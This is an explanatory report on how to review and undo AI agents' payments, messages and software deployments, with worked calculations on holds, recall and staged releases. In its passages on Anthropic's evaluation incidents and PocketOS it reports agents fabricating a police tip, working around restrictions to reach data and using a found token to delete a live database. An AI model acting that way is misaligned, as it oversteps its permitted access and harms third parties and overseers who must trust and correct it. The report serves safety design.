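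Instant payment systems, such as FedNow in the United States, move money within seconds and make settlement final at once, so the payer has no window in which to undo a payment. The user's bank can ask for the $500 back, but the cupboard firm has to agree. Immediate finality helps honest sellers because they can release goods straight away without worrying about a chargeback three months later.

Since October 2024, banks in the UK's Faster Payments system have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes the requirement. The requirement wouldn't cover the payment to Rosa's Kitchens, because nobody deceived the user or the agent.

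### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain. Once those computers have confirmed a transfer, usually no operator can reverse it. A token's issuer can sometimes freeze tokens, but the sender has no right to demand this. In February 2026 an AI agent gave away all its holdings of a cryptocurrency token on a blockchain.

According to ForkLog, on 20 February the developer Nick Pash gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn this into $1 million. Other people then created a memecoin, a token based on a joke, named after the agent. An X user asked the agent for a small sum to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. On 22 February the agent posted that it had meant to send four dollars but had instead sent everything it had, "a quarter million dollars".

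Reports agree that the transfer happened but differ on its value and cause. *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) values the tokens at roughly $250,000 and attributes the mistake to a bug that multiplied the intended number by 1,000. *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) values them at about $441,000. It attributes the mistake to a crash that wiped the agent's knowledge of its balance but left its wallet intact, so that the agent mistook all its tokens for a small recent purchase.

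The second explanation fits the agent's post better. A thousandth of $250,000 is $250, not $4, though the agent may have been careless about the figure. Neither valuation necessarily shows what the recipient could have sold the tokens for, because selling so many at once would probably have lowered the price.

The agent evidently noticed the mistake soon afterwards, but it couldn't undo the transfer and could only have asked for the tokens back. It continued to offer people smaller token rewards. A limit of, say, $100 per transfer would have prevented most of the loss under either explanation, as long as the wallet enforced the limit and the agent couldn't change it.

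### How a hold moves review before the effect

A hold puts a delay between ordering a payment and making it. For example, the agent orders a payment at noon, and the money leaves at noon the next day unless someone cancels. The reviewer checks the order after the agent has placed it but before the money moves, so cancelling doesn't require persuading the recipient to give a refund. Gray's rule that real actions should wait for the commit has the same effect.

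The length of the hold is the reviewer's undo window. Stripe lists a shorter limit for Visa payments that the seller starts, such as a subscription renewal on a saved card: 4 days and 18 hours, or 114 hours. With a weekly review and evenly spread mistakes, even if every seller waits until the last moment to capture, the reviewer can catch at most

114 / 168 ≈ 68%

of the mistakes before the money moves. Sellers rarely wait that long, so the real share will be lower.

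A more basic weakness of a card hold as a safeguard for the user is that the seller controls it. The seller can capture the money a minute after authorization, whether or not anyone has reviewed the purchase. A company that wants a reliable review period should keep its agent's orders in its own queue and send them to the bank only after review. This also works for payment methods without a separate capture step, which, according to Stripe, include ACH.

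The designer also has to choose what happens if nobody responds. An uncaptured card authorization lapses and the user keeps the money. Railway's delayed deletion, by contrast, goes ahead after 48 hours. A payment hold that lapses stops mistakes that nobody notices, but it also blocks the rent if the reviewer is on holiday. If the hold ends in payment instead, the rent gets paid, but a mistake is stopped only if someone finds it in time.

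### The UK's rule on suspicious payments

UK law lets a bank hold a payment after the customer has ordered it. Normally the bank must get the money to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) allows a longer delay, until the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order, on these conditions:

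- The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.
- It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.
- It uses the delay to contact the payer or another relevant party, such as the police, and waits no longer than it needs to.
- By the end of the business day after it received the order, it tells the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.

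For a payment ordered on a Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Thursday to decide, if there are no public holidays. The rule covers payments in sterling within the UK that the payer has authorised. It does not cover payments that the recipient starts, such as ordinary card purchases.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) adds that a payment is not suspicious just because it is unusual. The bank needs facts that point to fraud. During the delay the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it. Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them, so a company that relies on the rule as a safeguard for its agent should check its contract.

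The rule would not have helped with a UK version of the Rosa's Kitchens payment, because a mistake by the payer's own agent is not fraud by someone else. It might help if a criminal had hidden false payment details in a web page and the agent had followed them. But the bank would have to suspect the fraud by the end of the next business day, and there could be a dispute about whether the payer had authorised the payment. To hold a payment because an agent seemed to be making an error, a bank would need some other legal basis.

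### What agent payment protocols provide

Several groups have written protocols, or shared technical rules, for payments by agents. They deal with permission in much more detail than with reversal.

Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and, according to Chargeflow, donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is built around mandates, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and pay. When the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve it. When the user is away, the process works like this:

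1. The user approves a set of limits on a screen that ordinary software controls, not a language model.
2. The agent chooses a purchase, and the seller signs a description of it.
3. The agent signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, and links both to the seller's description.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the provider of the card or other payment details checks the payment. Either can refuse.
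5. Both sides return signed receipts.

This could have prevented the $500 mistake if the user had named Rosa's Kitchen as the only permitted seller, because the check would have failed before any money moved. But if the user's only limit had been "a deposit of up to $500", both checks would have passed.

The mandates and receipts can then serve as evidence in a dispute, since they show what the user approved and what each party saw, but the AP2 specification leaves resolving the dispute to others. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) identifies the same gap, noting that the records do not help a user whose agent buys something the user didn't approve. They could even hurt the user's case, because a signed limit of $500 with no named seller is good evidence that the agent had authority to pay the cupboard firm.

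A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a conference panel about how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, covers checkout. According to TinyFish's *Money Complains in Structured Formats*, the protocol can record changes to an order, including refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes. It gives agents and sellers a common way to report a refund, but it doesn't oblige the seller to give one. TinyFish also describes Mastercard's Agent Pay, which requires agents to register before they can pay and has a process for explaining payments that a customer does not recognise.

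A third protocol, x402, lets agents pay websites directly, usually in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value such as one dollar. The agent requests data, the website replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment and gets the data. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that nobody can reverse x402's basic payment once it has gone through. They think this suits small data purchases but not flights or hotel rooms, which people often cancel.

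The proposal builds on a design from Coinbase and Shopify that recreates the card hold on a blockchain. The buyer's money goes into escrow, an account run by a program that neither side controls. An operator then instructs the program to pay the seller or return the money. If the operator does neither before the hold expires, the buyer can take the money back without anyone's help. The program can also send refunds after the seller has been paid, but only until a set date.

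Mohammadkhani and colleagues add rules to coordinate the escrow with the seller's own deadlines. Otherwise an airline might issue a ticket just before the buyer reclaims the money. They define a safety margin

*M* = *T*ₛ + *T*ᵢ + *T*_f + δ,

where *T*ₛ is the time the operator takes to send the payment instruction, *T*ᵢ is the time until the blockchain includes it, *T*_f is the time until it becomes final, and δ allows for differences between clocks. If these are 60, 30, 20 and 10 seconds, *M* is two minutes. When the buyer can reclaim the money at 3 p.m., the airline has to stop issuing tickets by 2:58.

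Escrow moves some of the risk to the operator, who could pay the seller before the seller has delivered. The buyer would then depend on a challenge or refund, and a refund can fail if the seller's account is empty. Mohammadkhani and colleagues would limit this risk by keeping part of each seller's income in reserve and capping the total a seller might have to refund. They work for XDC AI, which would be the operator in their version. They have not yet measured how the system performs in use.

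### Is getting the money back as good as undoing the payment?

One can fairly object that the reversibility condition is too strict for payments, because money is interchangeable. If the cupboard firm returns $500 next month, the user can spend it just as well as the original $500. Accountants have long corrected mistakes with new entries instead of erasing the old ones. Gray said in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* that the builders of workflow systems had largely concluded that the accountants were right.

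The objection works well for Rosa's Kitchens. The firm has a name and an address, it presumably has $500, and the loss can't exceed $500. Suppose the user has a 95% chance of getting the money back and spends $15 worth of time on it. If *q* is the chance of recovery, *A* the amount and *c* the cost of trying, the expected loss is

(1 − *q*)*A* + *c* = 0.05 × $500 + $15 = $40.

That is annoying but tolerable for most people. If the agent had sent the money to a stranger's blockchain address and the chance of recovery were 5%, the expected loss would be $490.

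The size of the payment matters too. If an agent with no payment cap sends $250,000 by mistake, the same 95% chance of recovery leaves its owner with an expected loss of $12,500, plus the cost of recovery. The owner could still lose the whole $250,000. A small business that might survive a hundred $500 mistakes might not survive that loss.

A payer can sometimes get their money back from someone other than the recipient, as long as that party is solvent and has a duty to pay. UK banks reimburse fraud victims even when the criminal has disappeared, and a company could insure itself against its agent's mistakes. This protects the payer but passes the loss to someone else. If an agent orders a $500 wedding cake with the wrong names on it and the card issuer sides with the customer, the customer gets the $500 back and the baker bears the cost of the cake.

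Even a full refund may leave the payer worse off. While the cupboard firm had the deposit, Rosa's Kitchen might have given the date to another customer. The user would get the $500 back but have no caterer. The UK rule on delayed payments has a similar limit. If a bank's delay makes a customer late with a bill, the bank must cover the resulting charges and interest. But the FCA says the rule doesn't cover wider losses, such as an investment the customer couldn't make in time.

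For modest sums paid to known businesses, compensation is nearly as good as reversing the payment, so a company can reasonably let its agent pay first and review later. But claims also have deadlines, and the company has to review the payments before they pass. In the 3 March example, the user had 88 days to dispute the charge. A company that audits its agent's card payments once a year would find most of the mistakes too late to dispute them.

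### What holds cost

Every hold also delays the payments that were correct. Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are mistakes, the average payment is $500, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes during the hold. If none of that money would otherwise come back, the hold saves an average of

0.01 × 0.80 × $500 = $4

per payment. It is worth having if the delay and the review together cost less than $4 per payment. If the company could recover most of the money anyway, the saving is smaller. For an x402 payment of one cent, the same calculation gives less than a hundredth of a cent, so no human review could pay for itself. A cap on the agent's total spending makes more sense there.

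Delaying a payment for review takes up the reviewer's time and can also disrupt the purchase. Airlines and hotels hold seats and rooms for limited periods, so a fare may be gone if the reviewer takes a day to approve it. Sellers also wait longer for their money and may not ship until it arrives.

Delayed payments can also cause confusion. Some firms warned the FCA that a seller who receives no money may assume the customer has cancelled, only for the payment to arrive days later. They also pointed out that an outside service that starts a payment for a customer can't cancel it during the delay. An agent that started such a payment might pay again by another route, just as agents in UndoBench repeated requests when a reply got lost. A service that holds payments should therefore tell the agent that the payment is pending, and the agent's software should block a second attempt until the first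 has gone through or failed.

To save time, a company might hold only large payments and payments to new recipients. That rule would have held the deposit to Rosa's Kitchens, but it would also have held a correct deposit to Rosa's Kitchen, because the user had never paid either firm. The reviewer would still have had to notice the extra "s" to catch the mistake.

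## Messages: the false tip to Philadelphia police

A refund can return the full amount an agent paid out by mistake, but a message can't be undone this way because nobody can make its readers forget it. In July 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic took more than ten weeks to notice.

### What the model sent

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case without naming the police department, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves. In an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. The model filled in the tip form and submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

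According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and had seen "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model also left the name and contact fields blank. The police therefore could not have replied.

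Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The rules were mainly meant to prevent the loss of data or money and the exposure of private information, and a false tip causes none of these. The ban on giving out personal data may explain why the contact fields were blank. If so, a sensible precaution made the tip harder to trace.

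A ban on submitting any form would have prevented the tip, but it would also have stopped the model from using most search boxes, which are forms too. A better rule would forbid submitting forms that send something to a person or organisation.

The report's other cases include another sensitive form, a software flaw that Claude exploited, and restrictions that it got around to reach data. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction blocked Claude and it was doing roughly what the test had asked for.

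### Eighty-one days

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records. It had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam.

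The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to three months. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident, which is *D* in the timing condition, and another nine to report it. Those nine days made no difference here, but they would have if a detective had been working on the tip.

The police had the tip, but apparently nothing in it showed that a model had written it. They asked Anthropic to stop its systems from affecting the city "without the city's knowledge". Few developers seem to have planned for people in this position. Only one of the 63 papers and documents in Shi and DiFranzo's survey clearly described a way for those affected to challenge an agent's action.

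Anthropic writes that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but it was largely luck. If nobody read the tip, it could have been withdrawn at any time during the 81 days. An employee who noticed it on the morning of 19 July could have phoned the police and asked them to discard it, with no effect on the investigation.

The employee couldn't have known that, though. A message can be undone only until someone reads it, and the sender often can't tell when that happens. This is a good practical reason for Waghmare and Sufi's rule that delivery to outsiders counts as irreversible, even though some delivered messages go unread for months.

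### Why a message differs from a deletion

Deleted information can be restored from a single surviving copy, but a message can be undone only by deleting every copy before anyone reads it.

Suppose a company has *n* backups of a file and each has a chance *s* of surviving a deletion. If the chances are independent, the company can recover the file with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Now suppose an agent emails the file to *n* people by mistake, and the company has a chance *r* of removing each copy unread. The probability that nobody reads the file is

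*r*ⁿ.

Extra copies make a deletion easier to undo but a disclosure harder to contain. With *n* = 3 and both chances at 90%, the company has a 99.9% chance of recovering the deleted file but only a 72.9% chance of containing the email. With 40 recipients, the chance of containing the email falls to about 1.5%.

Readers also act on what they read. If a detective had read the tip and spent two days questioning people on that street, deleting the tip then would not have ended the search, because the detective would still have believed it. Deletion alone might even have made things worse, since a colleague checking the source of the lead would have found nothing.

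The detective would need a correction. It would end the search, but it would not give back the two days or undo the questioning of a resident whom the police had treated as a suspect. A correction is compensation in the same sense as a refund, and it repairs more if it arrives sooner.

Corrections also help only when the information was false. If an agent emails a patient's real diagnosis to the wrong person, the sender can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the email, but the recipient will still know the diagnosis.

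### Send delays, recall and deletion

Email and chat services offer several features that seem to undo sending a message. Some hold the message before delivery, while others remove a copy that has already arrived.

| Feature | Where the message is when someone cancels it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's Undo Send | Still with Gmail, for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds | Hold: the recipient never gets the message |
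| Scheduled sending | Still with the sender's email service, until the chosen time | Hold: the recipient never gets the message |
| Outlook's message recall | In the recipient's mailbox | Removes the copy, which undoes the message only if nobody has read it |
| Deleting a chat message | In the conversation, where others may have read it | Removes the copy, which undoes the message only if nobody has read it |

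Gmail's window is 5 seconds unless the user chooses a longer one. It suits a person who notices a wrong address just after clicking "send". It is of almost no use to someone who reviews an agent's email once a day. Even with the 30-second setting and mistakes spread evenly over the day, the share still open to reversal when the review begins is

30 / 86,400 ≈ 0.035%,

or about one mistake in 2,900. The delay also belongs to Gmail's own apps. A message that an agent sends through Gmail's programming interface normally goes out at once, much as deletions through Railway's interface used to skip the delay in its dashboard.

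Scheduled sending gives the reviewer a more useful window. If an agent schedules its overnight email for 10 a.m., an employee who starts at 9 a.m. has an hour to read it and cancel any mistakes. The company can also have the agent save drafts for an employee to send, so the review has no deadline. This works only if the agent can't send the drafts itself.

Outlook's recall feature works only within one organisation that uses Microsoft's email service. If an agent emails a salary list to a colleague, recall may remove it from the colleague's mailbox, but it can't remove a copy sent to a customer. A notice that the recall succeeded confirms that the colleague's copy is gone, not that the colleague never read or photographed it.

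Deleting a chat message has the same weakness, and phone or email notifications may have already shown the text to people who never opened the conversation. GoEX treats deleting a Slack message as the reversal of sending it. That is accurate for what Slack stores, but a user who sees "undone" may wrongly conclude that no colleague saw the message.

None of these features would have helped with the police tip, because the model sent it through a web form. Anthropic would have needed its own queue to hold anything the model tried to submit. A queue that released each form after 48 hours would also have failed, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip. In a test, it is better for unreviewed forms to expire unsent by default, since nobody is waiting for a message that a model made up as an exercise and the company loses little by never sending it.

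### Leaked data and public posts

Leaks raise the same problem with more at stake. Waghmare and Sufi note that a backup can restore lost data but cannot undo a disclosure. Under their scheme, a company can get a lower class only by changing the action so that nothing reaches outsiders, for example by having the agent draft an email instead of sending it.

The version control system Git keeps every earlier version of a project, which makes bad edits easy to undo but can make leaks harder to clean up. If an agent adds a file containing a password to a public software project, the ordinary fix is a new commit that removes the file, but anyone who looks through the history can still find the password.

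If a password leaks, the company can make it useless by changing it. This doesn't reverse the disclosure, but it prevents further harm if the company acts before someone uses the password, even if someone has already read it. The company can also replace a leaked card number, with more trouble, but not a customer's medical history. After-the-fact review is therefore much more useful for leaked credentials than for leaked personal information.

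With a public post, the number of readers grows over time, so early deletion has some value. Suppose half of a post's eventual readers see it in the first two hours, half of the rest in the next two, and so on. If someone deletes it after *D* hours, the share who have already read it is

1 − (½)^(*D*/2).

If an agent posts a false statement about a competitor at 3 a.m. and an employee deletes it at 3:30 a.m., about 16% of its potential readers will have seen it. By 9 a.m., 87.5% will have. The calculation leaves out screenshots and archived copies, which can reach new readers after the deletion. The company has to publish a correction for those who have already read the post, but many of them may never see the correction.

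### What Anthropic changed

After its investigation, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its condition for restoring access, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is to confirm that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic is also modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

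Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a PyTorchKR forum post that summarises the report in Korean. These would specify which sites the model may use and what it may do there. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic combines instructions with training and classifiers, software that looks for unwanted behaviour.

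### When learning from a sent message is enough

These changes are good evidence that irreversible actions are worth reviewing. Without the review, the police might never have learned that the tip was false, and the test might have kept submitting forms. A company would be wrong to stop reading its agent's sent messages because it can't unsend them.

The changes protect other police departments from later tips, but Philadelphia had already had the July tip for 72 days by the time Anthropic reviewed it. Telling the police did address this tip, since it would have stopped any further work on it, but it could not have recovered work already done.

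Whether that is enough depends partly on how often the mistake recurs. Suppose an agent submits 200 forms a day, one in 2,000 is a false report, and each false report wastes two hours of an official's time. The agent then wastes an average of

200 × (1 / 2,000) × 2 = 0.2 hours a day.

Officials lose about 14 hours if the company finds and fixes the problem after 72 days, and at most 1.4 hours on average if it does so within a week. If nobody ever looks, they lose 73 hours a year. Review can't reverse a false report that has already been sent, but it prevents most of the harm by stopping later ones.

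Later review can limit a single large harm without undoing it. Suppose a false tip names a real man as the killer and the police arrest him. Discovering the tip a day later may shorten his detention and prevent a second arrest, but he will already have spent a night in a cell.

The two cases can be connected because the same form can be used to send both kinds of tip. The July tip named nobody, but a model could as easily have typed in a name. If one false report in 1,000 does severe harm and the rest each waste two hours, an agent that submits about 36 false reports a year, the rate above, has about a 3.6% chance of causing at least one severe case in that time. If the company fixes the problem after 72 days, when the agent has submitted about seven, the chance is about 0.7%. Reviewing mild mistakes can therefore protect people from severe ones, and reviewing the July tip may have done so.

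This works only if mild mistakes come first and someone recognises them as warnings. At PocketOS, the agent's first known deletion was the live database. Reviewers get no warning when an agent has only one chance to send a confidential file to the wrong person, or when its mistakes are rare but nearly always serious.

Who bears the risk of a mistake also matters. When an agent makes a bad payment, its owner often loses the money and so has a strong reason to decide carefully how much risk to take. With the false tip, Anthropic learned from the mistake, but the police and the victim's family bore the risk without having agreed to take part in a test. A company may reasonably decide to learn from mistakes in messages to its own staff, but the same reasoning is much weaker for messages to strangers, however small the expected harm.

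Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access doesn't specify how quickly its monitoring must catch a mistake. A monitor that flagged a form an hour after the model submitted it would be a large improvement on 72 days. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, because the tip was sitting in spam. But if an officer reads tips as they arrive, the monitor has to check the form before the model submits it.

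## Software deployments: sandboxes, staging environments and rollback

Software teams can try a change on a copy of their service, release it to a few users first, and return to the old version if something goes wrong.

Suppose a concert ticket site handles 2 million requests an hour, and the company asks an agent to give members a 10% discount. The agent's code mostly works, but it takes the discount off twice when a member pays partly with a gift voucher. The agent also tidies the database by copying old promotional codes into a new table and deleting the column that held them.

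The table shows this change moving from draft to live service and back. A deployment puts a new version of software into use, and a rollback here means returning to the previous version.

| Stage | What a reviewer can see | What the team can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The changed files and the results of tests | Everything that stayed inside, by throwing it away |
| Staging environment | How the new version works with copies of the site's other parts | Everything in the copy, by rebuilding it |
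| Release to 1% of requests | Errors and sales from a few real customers | The code, but not what those customers bought or read |
| Full release | Errors and sales from everyone, including rare cases | The code, but with far more purchases to correct |
| After rollback | What the faulty version left behind | Only what the team can correct separately |

As a software change moves from sandbox to staging to production, reviewers learn more about how it behaves, but the team can undo less of its effect. For example, a bug that applies a voucher discount twice may be discovered only when real customers use real vouchers, and by then some of them have paid the wrong price.

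### Reading the draft

Traditionally, a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code. Agents now write changes faster than colleagues can read them. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites the hosting company Vercel's figure that agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments in June 2026, up from under 3% six months earlier. Many of these deployments were previews that the public never used. paddo also cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, which shows that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

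Reviewers may also miss more than they think when they read code. In a New Relic survey of 200 engineering leaders, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human code at the time of review, but 78% reported more incidents in live systems that they could trace to it. These results suggest that code can look good at review and still fail. They are weak evidence that review is getting worse, because companies may be releasing more AI-written code and the survey did not match reviewed changes with their later failures.

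The double discount is one such mistake. If the voucher code is in a file that the agent didn't change, the reviewer sees only a 10% discount that looks correct.

### A sandbox that collects changes

The agent also runs commands while it works, for example to install software or clean up old files. A conventional sandbox, such as a container, gives these commands a separate environment. The user copies in the files they need and copies out the results. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, describe a different kind of sandbox, built by a team from Brown University and three other institutions. Their Linux tool, `try` (called `ef` in an earlier draft), lets a program work with the user's own files but collects its changes for review:

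1. The tool creates an empty temporary layer and places it over the real files, so that the program sees both as one set.
2. When the program reads a file, it gets the copy in the temporary layer if there is one, and otherwise the real file.
3. When the program changes a file, the new version goes into the temporary layer. When it deletes a file, the tool puts a marker there that hides the real file from the program.
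4. When the program ends, the tool lists what it added, modified and deleted. The user can apply all the changes, discard them all, or choose some of them.

Lamprou and colleagues describe a short script, written by a language model, that is meant to empty its own folder. If someone runs it from the wrong place, one step fails and the script deletes every file the user has permission to delete. Under `try`, the user sees the home folder on the list of deletions and discards the changes before they affect the real files.

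For the user, this feels like reviewing a finished result, which is what Patil and colleagues wanted from GoEX. But the tool doesn't need an undo log or a model-written inverse action, because the real files haven't changed yet. A reviewer can discard the changes at any time, as long as the user has kept the temporary layer.

The tool can stack layers, so that a second command runs with the first command's unapplied changes in place. This matters for agents because their steps depend on each other. An agent that installs a program in one step has to be able to run it in the next, even if the user has not yet approved either step.

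### How well it works

Lamprou and colleagues tested the tool on 25 tasks, five of each type below. They compared its speed with that of running the tasks directly and in Docker, a widely used container system.

| Type of task | Time compared with running directly | Speed compared with Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 times as long | 1.3 to 225.7 times as fast |
| Programs whose steps depend on each other | 1.0 to 1.7 times as long | 1.1 to 18.7 times as fast |
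| Projects with risky automatic scripts | 1.0 to 1.3 times as long | 1.4 to 4.2 times as fast |
| Previews of what a command would do | 4.9 to 82.6 times as long | 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast |
| Finding out what standard commands read and write | 1.7 to 8.3 times as long | 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast |

The researchers applied the collected changes and compared checksums, short codes computed from file contents, across the whole file system. The files matched those from running the task directly.

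The largest slowdown, which is small in absolute terms, comes from tasks that compared `try` with preview modes built into the commands themselves. The previews took an average of 0.03 seconds because they only simulate the work, while `try` took 0.26 seconds because it runs the command for real in a temporary layer. Few people would notice the difference in one command, but an agent that runs thousands of very short ones might slow down noticeably. The 225.7-fold speed advantage over Docker is unusual because it comes from a task that only searches for files, where Docker still has to set up and remove a container.

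Running a command in a temporary layer is slower than simulating its effects, but it can be more accurate. The built-in preview of the copying program rsync left some effects out of its log file, while `try`, which uses a temporary layer, reported them all. A simulated preview can miss effects because its developer has to remember to describe each one, whereas a real run produces them.

These tests measured whether the list of changes is correct. The paper has only anecdotes about whether people notice a bad change on the list. Users often discarded changes when a program had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than they expected. Several students ran whole agent sessions under `try` and inspected the files before applying any changes.

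Long lists of changes will be harder to review. In the earlier draft, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou and colleagues also tested the installation of four software packages, each of which created between 7,391 and 8,565 files. Users are unlikely to read such a list line by line. They can filter it by folder, and an add-on uses a language model to summarise the changes, most important first. If the summary leaves out an important file, the user may approve that change without having seen it.

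Applying only some of the changes is risky too. A new file can't go into a new folder that the user has rejected, and the tool warns the user when this happens. It would be much harder to warn a user who accepts new code but rejects the settings it needs, because each file is valid by itself.

The real files may also have changed while the user was deciding. According to the paper, applying a modified file replaces the original with the version from the temporary layer. Any edits a colleague made to the original in the meantime would presumably be lost, as they were under whole-file restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A delay therefore makes applying the changes riskier, though it doesn't make discarding them any harder.

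### Effects that leave the sandbox

The temporary layer holds changes to files, but not emails, payments or requests to a database on another computer. According to SourceForge's description of `try`, commands can still make network calls, and the project doesn't present the tool as a full security sandbox.

One of the packages in the earlier draft, version 3.7.2 of the code analyser eslint-scope, contained an installation script that read the user's access tokens and sent them over the network. If a user installs it with the network on and then discards the changes, the computer's files are restored, but a stranger still has the tokens. To prevent the leak, the user has to hide the file with the tokens or switch off the network before installing the package. The sandbox tool supports both.

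Switching off the network is often impractical for a coding agent because it needs to download packages and to connect to its model, unless the model runs on the same computer. It is more practical to allow connections only to listed addresses and to keep live credentials out of the sandbox. Anthropic's test model reached the Philadelphia police because its test had access to the live internet.

Commercial sandboxes can have the same gap. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces isolated virtual machines in which coding agents can save checkpoints of files and try several approaches in parallel. Users can also connect a machine to their private network so that the agent can work with existing services and databases. If the agent then deletes a table in the live database, discarding the machine won't restore it. A company therefore can't judge how much protection a sandbox gives without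 checking what the agent can reach from inside it.

Lamprou and colleagues also put deliberate evasion outside the scope of `try`, which they designed for accidents. That is reasonable for a badly written script, but an agent's behavior can fall between accident and deliberate evasion. An agent may have no wish to do harm and still look for a way around a restriction that keeps it from finishing its task, as Claude did in several of the cases that Anthropic reported.

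### The staging environment

Once the discount code passes its tests in the sandbox, the team deploys it to the staging environment, a copy of the whole site. The reviewer can log in there as a pretend member, put tickets in a basket and watch the price change. The code runs with the payment pages, the email service and the database, so staging can reveal mistakes that involve more than one part of the site. If the new version breaks the copy, the team rebuilds it.

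The reviewer finds more faults when the copy closely resembles the real site. The double discount appears only when a member pays partly with a voucher, so the reviewer will miss it if all the test members in the staging database pay by card. Copying real customer records would help, since they contain combinations that nobody would think to invent. But then a mistake in staging can leak real data, and a test of the confirmation email can reach thousands of real customers if the copy uses the live email service.

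The reverse problem occurs when a staging environment holds credentials for production. PocketOS's agent was working in staging when it found the token it used to delete the production database.

Some differences between the staging copy and the real system come from deployment itself. During a gradual release, the old and new versions run side by side, but the staging copy usually contains only one of them. A related problem caused an outage of Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that routes web traffic, on 29 October 2025. According to paddo, two versions of the service's control system handled valid customer settings and together produced settings that triggered a hidden bug. The outage lasted eight and a half hours. Microsoft released changes in stages and had saved a working configuration, but it had no test that covered both versions at once.

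### Releasing to a small share of users

After staging, the ticket site can send a small share of its requests to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the site receives *R* requests an hour, the new version handles a share *p* of them, and the team needs *D* hours to find and stop a fault, the number of requests exposed to it is

*R* × *p* × *D*.

With 2 million requests an hour and a fault found after 30 minutes, the two extremes are:

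- Release to 1%: 2,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10,000 requests.
- Full release: 2,000,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 1,000,000 requests.

If one request in 500 is a purchase by a member with a voucher, the first release produces 20 wrong prices and the second produces 2,000.

The hundredfold difference holds only if the team finds the fault equally fast in both cases, but a smaller release produces evidence more slowly. Suppose an automatic check raises an alarm after 20 double discounts. That takes 10,000 requests on average, however widely the team has released the change. The alarm comes after 18 seconds with a full release and after 30 minutes at 1%. If the alarm stopped the new version instantly, both releases would expose the same number of requests.

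People don't respond instantly, though. If an engineer needs ten minutes after the alarm to stop the new version, the full release exposes about 343,000 requests and the 1% release about 13,300, a reduction by a factor of about 26. Almost all of that reduction comes from the time the engineer takes to respond, so a team with fast automatic rollback gains less from gradual release than the simple calculation suggests.

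Most teams increase the share in steps. paddo reports that Vercel goes through 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each step. If the ticket site followed this schedule, and its users all made requests at the same rate, the exposure would depend on when someone found the fault:

| Fault found after | Gradual release | Immediate full release | Gradual as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
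| 30 minutes | 50,000 | 1 million | 5% |
| 10 hours | 1.4 million | 20 million | 7% |
| 20 hours | 6.8 million | 40 million | 17% |
| 3 days | 106.8 million | 144 million | 74% |
| 3 weeks | 970.8 million | 1,008 million | 96% |

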